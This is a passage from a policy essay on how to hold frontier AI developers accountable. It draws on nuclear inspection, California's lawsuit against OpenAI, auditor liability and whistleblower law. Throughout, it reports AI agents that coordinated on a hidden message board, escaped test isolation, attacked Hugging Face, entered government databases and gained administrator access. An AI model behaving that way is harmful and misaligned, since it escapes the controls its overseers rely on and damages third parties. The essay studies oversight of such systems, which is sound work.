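Governments want to use powerful AI as well as control it. In June 2026, the same month as Trump's order on reviewing models, the White House told the national security agencies to adopt AI rapidly for intelligence and warfighting (Hecht, Barron and Teo, 2026, *AI: The Washington Report*). If the NSA's reviewers discover that a model can break into foreign computers, they have found a danger that the agency's own hackers could use as a tool.

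The NSA has faced this conflict before. For more than five years it kept quiet about a flaw in Microsoft Windows it was using for spying. It warned Microsoft in 2017, after learning that someone had stolen its hacking tool. Attackers used the tool that May in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The NSA was not solely to blame, because many of the trusts had not installed Microsoft's fix, but an earlier warning would have given them years longer to do so.

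The NSA can still help review models. It knows more about cyberattacks than almost anyone, and a reviewer without that knowledge could miss the danger completely. But its conflict of interest is a reason to let someone else make the final decision, preferably an agency that doesn't buy or use the models. The government can also improve safety through its purchasing if it handles purchasing well. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants to require developers to pass federal reviews to stay eligible for government contracts. That would give reviewers some leverage without a licensing law, though only over companies that want the contracts.

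Congress has separated the promotion of an industry from its safety regulation before. The Atomic Energy Commission had both jobs for nuclear power until critics persuaded Congress that it could not do both properly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the safety work in 1975.

### Public inspectors and an industry body at nuclear plants

The NRC keeps inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. They have offices on site, work there full time, and must move on within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Federal rules give them the same immediate access as regular employees, so they have a legal right to the kind of access that Amodei and Altman promised. The rules also forbid the plant to warn its staff that an inspector is coming, unless the inspector asks it to.

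Private inspectors also visit nuclear plants. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund themselves. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies, and grades how well the plant is run. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the heads of the companies see each other's, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

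| Question | NRC | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| What does it ask for? | Compliance with legal safety requirements | Performance well above the legal minimum |
| Who does the checking? | Public inspectors, including residents | INPO staff and visitors from other plants |
| What does the public see? | Most inspection reports | Very little |
| What can it do about a bad plant? | Fine it, order changes or shut it down | Criticise it, tell the other companies and lower its grade |

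Engineers may admit more to an inspector from another plant, sent by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), if the admission won't appear in a newspaper. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff can read INPO's reports, so they benefit from admissions that engineers might not have made to them directly.

INPO and the NRC needed each other at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, as Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered a shutdown after a tip that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and let other utilities know. The company's two top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had much more influence once the NRC had shown that it would close a plant.

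American plants improved greatly over the same period. Emergency automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Reactors now produce about 90 percent of their maximum possible output, compared with less than 60 percent in 1980. But the NRC, INPO, better equipment and better training all arrived at roughly the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Financial incentives probably helped too, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety did not deteriorate, and by some measures improved, when utilities sold reactors to companies with stronger profit incentives.

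Two sets of inspectors can still miss a serious danger. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had suspected cracks at plants of this type and wanted an inspection by the end of 2001, but it let Davis-Besse run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that it did so largely to limit the owner's costs. The NRC had the access and the legal power to shut the plant, but it wanted something close to proof before using them.

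### Why AI developers are harder to inspect

About 95 nuclear reactors operate in the United States, and they work in broadly similar ways. If a valve fails in Ohio, inspectors know which other plants have the same valve. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can also compare each plant with dozens of others, which makes a bad grade informative. With only six AI developers building different systems, a regulator would struggle to tell whether the lowest-ranked one was dangerous or just less safe than the other five.

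When INPO began, most utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so an engineer from Georgia could show a plant in Illinois how to prevent an accident without their own utility losing customers. An Anthropic engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn things worth billions of dollars, so OpenAI would be very unlikely to let one in. The nuclear companies also believed that another accident anywhere could put them all out of business. AI developers may share some of that fear after the attacks of 2026, but an accident at one company could also send its customers to the others. An AI version of INPO would therefore need its own inspectors instead of visitors from rivals, and would lose much of what made INPO useful and cheap.

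The public half of the nuclear system looks easier to copy. The NRC has well over 100 resident inspectors, while placing ten at each of six AI developers would take 60. Permanent inspectors are also more useful at a company that changes its models every few weeks than at a power station that has changed little in 40 years. A resident inspector at OpenAI in 2026 would have been there throughout the two months between the agents' first use of their message board and the attack.

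Whether the resident inspector would have stopped the attack is much less certain, since OpenAI's own staff had seen the messages and not understood them. A nuclear inspector who finds a fault can show that the plant has broken a detailed technical rule. An inspector at an AI developer would have had only some strange messages and a suspicion that something was wrong. To order a halt on that basis, the inspector would need a rule requiring developers to stop when their agents evade isolation, even if nobody can yet explain why the agents did it.

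## Who answers when oversight fails

If an inspector at OpenAI had seen the agents' messages in May and let the tests continue, Hugging Face would have wanted an explanation from the inspector as well as the company. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability roughly as a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. OpenAI's reports on the attack don't meet this definition, however candid they are, because OpenAI decided what to explain and most readers had no power over the company.

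A developer may have to explain itself to its directors, to a regulator and, if someone sues, to a judge. An auditor answers mainly to the client that hired it, and a regulator answers to courts and the legislature. So far developers have had to do most of the explaining, and California's lawsuit is the main attempt to make one explain itself under oath.

### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two very general areas of law, one of which is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models in secure environments with robust monitoring, but broke its own internal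 policies and kept testing after it had evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

The other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning roughly that it unreasonably interferes with the safety or comfort of a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe tests could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than they benefit society, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

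Nuisance law began with things like blocked roads and foul smells, and American courts disagree about how broadly it applies. Oklahoma's supreme court refused in 2021 to apply it to opioid painkillers. A California appeals court accepted it in 2017 against companies that promoted lead paint for use inside homes, so Bonta probably has a better chance in California than he would in many other states. But lead paint had already poisoned many children, while most of the harm described in the complaint, to power grids, hospitals and banks, has not happened.

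No court has tested any of the allegations. The most quoted figure comes from the complaint, which says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, though Bonta made them sound like 80 similar attacks when he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Some may have been trivial, but clearly not all were if the complaint is right that agents entered foreign government databases holding sensitive health information and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

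Outsiders can't yet tell the trivial cases from the serious ones, and Bonta blames OpenAI. He says the company answered his subpoenas with a little public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties about selected incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation. If Bonta is right, OpenAI has told a public authority how often it lost control but hasn't explained most of what happened.

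OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, gave the Associated Press a very different account. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. A company can have good reasons to resist a broad subpoena, especially if it covers documents that describe working attacks, though the company can usually ask a judge to keep them confidential.

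In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Pusateri mainly objects that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI is not the only developer with this problem, but TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September he was examining Anthropic too, so he may have started with the worst case.

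The fact that other developers share a problem is a poor excuse for handling it carelessly. It is a stronger objection to a court order, which would restrain OpenAI while its rivals carried on. In Gan's model of three racing developers, slowing only one reduced risk by about a quarter as much as slowing all three.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it operates, return money gained through unfair competition, and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both defendants, each would owe $200,000. If it counted every customer whom OpenAI had misled, each would owe $2.5 billion for a million customers. In 2022 a California appeals court accepted a generous count of violations when it upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson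 & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh.

The Foundation, a charity that Bonta supervises, held about 26 percent of the company at the restructuring, so it would in effect bear about 26 cents of each dollar the company paid. That gives Bonta a reason to care more about the orders than about the money.

The case has barely begun. Bonta was defending the suit in his newsletter six days after filing it, according to the latest report on the case, Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

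### Why the state used general law

Bonta compared AI to cars and toys, saying the law forbids building or testing things that can hurt people without proper safeguards, however new the technology is (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). General law has the advantage that it can apply to a swarm of agents attacking a software platform even if its drafters didn't foresee such an attack.

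The attack fell outside most of the definition of a safety incident in SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. The law punishes a developer for breaking its own published framework or misreporting, not for running dangerous tests. Bonta could perhaps have argued that OpenAI broke its promise to restrict models' internet connections by default, but the fines would have been small. Congress had not passed a federal law he could use instead.

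The 2025 restructuring agreement would have let Bonta ask a San Francisco court to enforce OpenAI's governance promises. He could have argued that the directors let commercial interests influence a safety decision, or that the company withheld information from its safety committee. But OpenAI's staff, not its directors, decided to resume the tests on 7 July. To win, Bonta would have needed to prove what the directors knew and what motivated them. For an unfair competition claim, he can instead compare OpenAI's public statements with its conduct, and much of that evidence comes from outside the board.

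A public official also has an advantage over private plaintiffs. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property, and they can't collect civil penalties. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by four nonprofits in November, uses the same law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It covers more of the industry than Bonta's case and cites a false tip that an Anthropic model allegedly sent to the Philadelphia police. Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits will have to show how the five developers caused them to lose money or property.

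Florida has tried to hold an individual responsible. The state Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announces claims against both Sam Altman and OpenAI for allegedly marketing ChatGPT while hiding serious risks. An executive who may have to pay personally has a stronger reason to ask about safety than one whose shareholders will pay, although companies often insure executives against such claims.

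The main weakness of general law is that a developer can't know in advance what it requires. OpenAI may have to wait years for a judge with no testing experience to decide whether its 2026 tests were unfair.

### Liability and regulation together

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares making companies pay for harm with setting rules beforehand. Liability has the advantage that companies usually know more than regulators about their own risks, and that courts need to spend time only on accidents that happen. But a company may be unable to pay for the harm or may escape a lawsuit altogether, and both possibilities favour rules.

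All four apply strongly to frontier AI. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund, Anthropic told investors in November that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could underwrite. The company responsible could also realistically escape a lawsuit, since a small hospital might never discover whose agent had copied its records.

The launch example shows how the two approaches can complement each other. A month's delay costs the developer $2 billion, the possible harm is $1 trillion, and the developer can pay $300 billion of it. This table compares three models that the regulator can't tell apart, assuming victims can always prove their case and the developer is strictly liable.

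| Model | Cut in the chance of harm from waiting | Value to society | Value to the company | Best choice for society | Company's choice under liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 points | $1 billion | $0.3 billion | Launch | Launch |
| Worrying | 0.5 points | $5 billion | $1.5 billion | Wait | Launch |
| Alarming | 1 point | $10 billion | $3 billion | Wait | Wait |

Liability leads the company, which uses knowledge only it has, to the right decision on the ordinary and alarming models, but not on the worrying one. A rule that made every developer wait a month would fix this but needlessly delay the ordinary model. Shavell shows in a companion paper that a state using both liability and rules should generally set a milder rule than one using rules alone, because the threat of lawsuits makes some of the riskier companies do more than the rule requires. This works only if a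 company can still lose a lawsuit after obeying the rule.

### Whether an audit should protect a developer in court

Early versions of SB 813, California's law on licensed verifiers, would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Under one version, a court would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim would have had to prove otherwise.

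This shield was meant to give developers a reason to join the voluntary scheme. They need one, because a developer that invites auditors in has to pay them, show them its secrets, and accept a written record of its faults that a victim's lawyer may later read.

But the shield could have increased the risk from the most dangerous models. In the table, the developer of the alarming model waits because waiting saves it $3 billion in expected damages. If its certificate defeated half of the claims, waiting would save only $1.5 billion and the developer would launch. A certificate that valuable would also increase demand for lenient certifiers.

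Critics objected in 2025 that developers would choose the people who decided whether victims could easily sue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2026 analysis does not discuss the old shield, but it notes that California had no settled framework for who may audit AI, what standards auditors must apply, or how to ensure their competence and independence. That gap would have undermined the shield, because a judge could hardly defer to a certificate without such a framework. The committee's amendments made an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, and the final law took the same approach.

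American medical law has gone both ways on whether a regulator's approval shields a company from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients could not bring most state-law claims over the design of a high-risk device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved after full review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a musician who had lost an arm keep her award against a drug maker, even though the FDA had approved the drug's warning label. The *Riegel* decision relied on reviews by a public agency that took about 1,200 hours each. A six-week private assessment of selected models is a much weaker reason to bar a victim's claim.

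California's compromise seems about right, because it lets a court ask what the auditors examined. An audit in June 2026 would be very relevant to the July attack if it had tested the isolation of OpenAI's cyber evaluations, but almost irrelevant if it had tested only ChatGPT's filters. An audit report could also count against a developer that had ignored its auditor's warning, which might discourage some developers from volunteering for audits. Compulsory audits would solve that problem without weakening victims' claims.

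### When the auditor should be liable

Even opponents of California's audit bills want auditors to face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a letter in which the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups ask for this.

How much auditors should pay is harder to decide. If an auditor charged $10 million for an audit that carried a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion claim, the expected cost of claims would equal the fee. Careful auditors would refuse the work, leaving it to firms with few assets to lose.

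New York's highest court faced a similar problem in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), after a lender relied on accounts that an accounting firm had carelessly approved. The court allowed the lender to sue for fraud but not for ordinary negligence, because negligence claims could leave accountants owing unlimited sums to people they had never met. California's supreme court took a similar view of auditors' negligence in 1992. Both cases concerned people who could have investigated a company themselves and had chosen to risk their money on it, whereas a hospital attacked by an AI agent did not choose to take the risk.

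European courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland, the verifier in the PIP breast implant scandal, was liable to patients, who had not knowingly chosen the risk. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim against the firm in 2017, but a Paris appeals court found it negligent in 2021.

A sensible liability rule for AI auditors would depend on what the auditor did wrong. An auditor that lies, or signs a conclusion it has no evidence for, should pay damages in full. One that carelessly misses a fault in something it agreed to examine should pay up to a limit, perhaps several times its fee, and carry insurance for that amount. An auditor should not be liable for dangers outside the agreed scope, provided its report states that scope clearly.

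The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers much more than this, but only when the harm is a catastrophe. The July attack did not meet the bill's definition of a catastrophe, so a verifier could apparently face an ordinary lawsuit over a similar attack but be nearly immune if an attack killed a hundred people.

Illinois has a less burdensome way to discourage carelessness. Its audit law will require the lead auditor to sign and certify the report, so a named person will have to defend the conclusions. The report must also list everyone who worked on it and any conflicts of interest they have.

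### Protecting people who report problems

Bonta has asked anyone with relevant information to contact his office, according to the Los Angeles Times. If OpenAI's answers to his subpoenas are as thin as he says, current and former employees may be his best source.

SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting problems. But the protection against retaliation might not cover an engineer on a product team who came across the agents' message board, and it wouldn't cover a contractor. Even a safety researcher who reported the board in May might have struggled to show that it threatened more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.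 California's broader whistleblower law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct, but dangerous testing may not break any law.

Companies can also discourage people from speaking without dismissing anyone. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It released former staff from these promises in 2024 after Vox reported on them.

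An auditor's staff need protection from their own employer as well as the developer. If Accenture's managers softened a finding about Anthropic to protect Accenture's other business with the company, an evaluator might want to tell the authorities. The Supreme Court ruled in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that the whistleblower rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protect employees of a listed company's contractors, which should now include Anthropic's evaluators. Those rules cover reports of fraud against shareholders, but not reports of a danger that Anthropic had honestly disclosed to investors. AI laws therefore need their own protection for auditors' staff, which should override any confidentiality agreement with the developer.

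Inspectors may need protection most when their work is secret. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers most civil servants but excludes the National Security Agency (NSA), whose staff have separate and generally weaker protection. Yet the American AI Security Act would have the NSA review frontier models. A reviewer who thought the NSA was clearing a dangerous model because the agency's hackers wanted to use it could go to an inspector general or the intelligence committees in Congress, but not to the press.

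People who report problems are sometimes wrong because they see only part of what a company is doing. That is a good reason to send reports first to an official who can demand the rest of the evidence, but it does not justify letting an employer punish an honest mistake.

### Whether more overseers dilute the blame

A common objection to dividing oversight is that sharing responsibility among several parties leaves none of them really responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands.

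Sharing responsibility can weaken incentives even if everyone behaves rationally. Suppose a precaution costs $6 million and removes a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion loss, which is an expected saving of $10 million. A developer liable for the whole loss would buy the precaution. If a court would make the auditor pay half, the developer would expect to save only $5 million and wouldn't buy it. The remedy is to keep the developer liable for the entire loss and punish the auditor separately for its own carelessness.

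Overseers may also relax because they expect someone else to catch the danger. They would have to relax a lot before adding a second overseer did harm. If one overseer working alone misses 20 percent of dangers, and two independent overseers each miss 40 percent, only 16 percent get past both. The calculation fails if the overseers aren't independent. Two overseers who read the same incomplete file from the developer will tend to miss the same dangers.

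The aftermath of the 737 MAX crashes supports the objection. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay about $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration. Prosecutors charged only one person, the pilot Mark Forkner, with misleading the agency about the flight-control software MCAS. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about a change to it, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

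The Hugging Face attack would have produced different arguments under each of the five pure arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who would have had to explain | Who could have imposed consequences | Likely excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | OpenAI's managers | OpenAI's directors; a court, if Hugging Face sued | Staff did not understand the messages |
| Company-written rules enforced by the state | OpenAI | The attorney general, if OpenAI had broken its framework | The framework did not forbid what happened |
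| Licensed private verifiers | OpenAI and its verifier | The state, which could punish OpenAI and revoke the verifier's licence | OpenAI cites the verifier's approval; the verifier says it never saw the logs |
| Direct public inspection | OpenAI and the inspectors | The agency, over OpenAI; the legislature, over the agency | OpenAI says the inspectors let the tests continue; the inspectors say no rule let them stop the tests |
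| Public operation | The agency running the laboratory | The legislature and, eventually, voters | The details are secret |

Self-regulation and public operation involve the fewest parties, so they make it easiest to tell whom to blame. But they might also have produced the worst explanations of what went wrong. OpenAI's directors would have been investigating a failure for which they may have been partly responsible, and a government laboratory could have classified the whole episode.

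A licensed verifier would have led to more blame-shifting, but some of it would have been informative. If accused of missing the message board, the verifier would have had every reason to show that OpenAI had not supplied the logs, and OpenAI to show that it had. Under self-regulation, no verifier would have been there to contradict OpenAI's account.

So the objection holds for some ways of dividing oversight, mainly those in which several parties share vague responsibility for the same decision. On 27 June OpenAI's responders advised that the company did not need to stop the evaluation. A rule could have required a named executive to decide whether to continue after agents escaped isolation, required the verifier to check the repair before a restart, and given the inspector 24 hours to object. Each would then have had to explain a different failure, and OpenAI would still have had to pay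 for the damage.

### What holds the regulator to account

American courts are better at stopping regulators from doing too much than at making them do enough. A developer ordered to halt training could challenge the order, and the agency would have to give a reasoned explanation. The Supreme Court insisted on such an explanation in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), after the government dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. But in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), it held that courts should usually not review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action.

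Victims can rarely get damages from the government either. In 1973 a fire on a Boeing 707 near Paris killed more than 120 people, and the airline and victims' families blamed American officials for certifying a plane with an unsafe lavatory waste bin. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), because Congress had protected the government's choices about how closely to check manufacturers. An official at an AI agency would therefore be more likely to be sued for stopping a safe model than for letting a dangerous one continue. But officials can also be blamed politically after an accident, which may make some of them too cautious.

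Legislatures can demand explanations for inaction, summon officials, change an agency's budget or powers, and share in appointing its leaders. Appointments became an issue during the debate on SB 813. The July version of the bill let the governor choose most members of the proposed standards commission. Encode, an advocacy group, objected that this could give one branch of government too much influence, and the bill's author agreed to let the leaders of each legislative chamber choose one member. The Chamber of Commerce objected that the commission's standards might become binding in practice without public comment or court review. The final law dropped the commission, but both concerns apply to any agency that writes safety standards.

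Elected officials may also want to be lenient with a rich industry. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this investment helped turn a state deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued OpenAI. California's voters elect the attorney general separately, so he does not depend on the governor, who has to balance the budget.

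Bonta should also explain how his office used its oversight powers. The restructuring agreement entitled his office to meet senior OpenAI executives every quarter, and the attack came more than eight months after he signed it. He has not published what his staff asked at those meetings, so voters can't tell whether the state failed to ask about the cyber tests or asked and got a false answer.

Written reasons would make that kind of failure easier to trace. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided in late 2001 to let the Davis-Besse reactor keep running, but it did not fully document its reasons until December 2002, nine months after workers found the hole in the reactor's lid. By then it was hard to separate what the agency had known when it made the decision from what it had learned since. An AI regulator that let a developer restart tests after its agents escaped could publish a short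 explanation the same day, omitting anything that would help an attacker. It could give the full version to a legislative committee. If the agents escaped again, the committee would know what evidence the regulator had relied on and who had accepted it.
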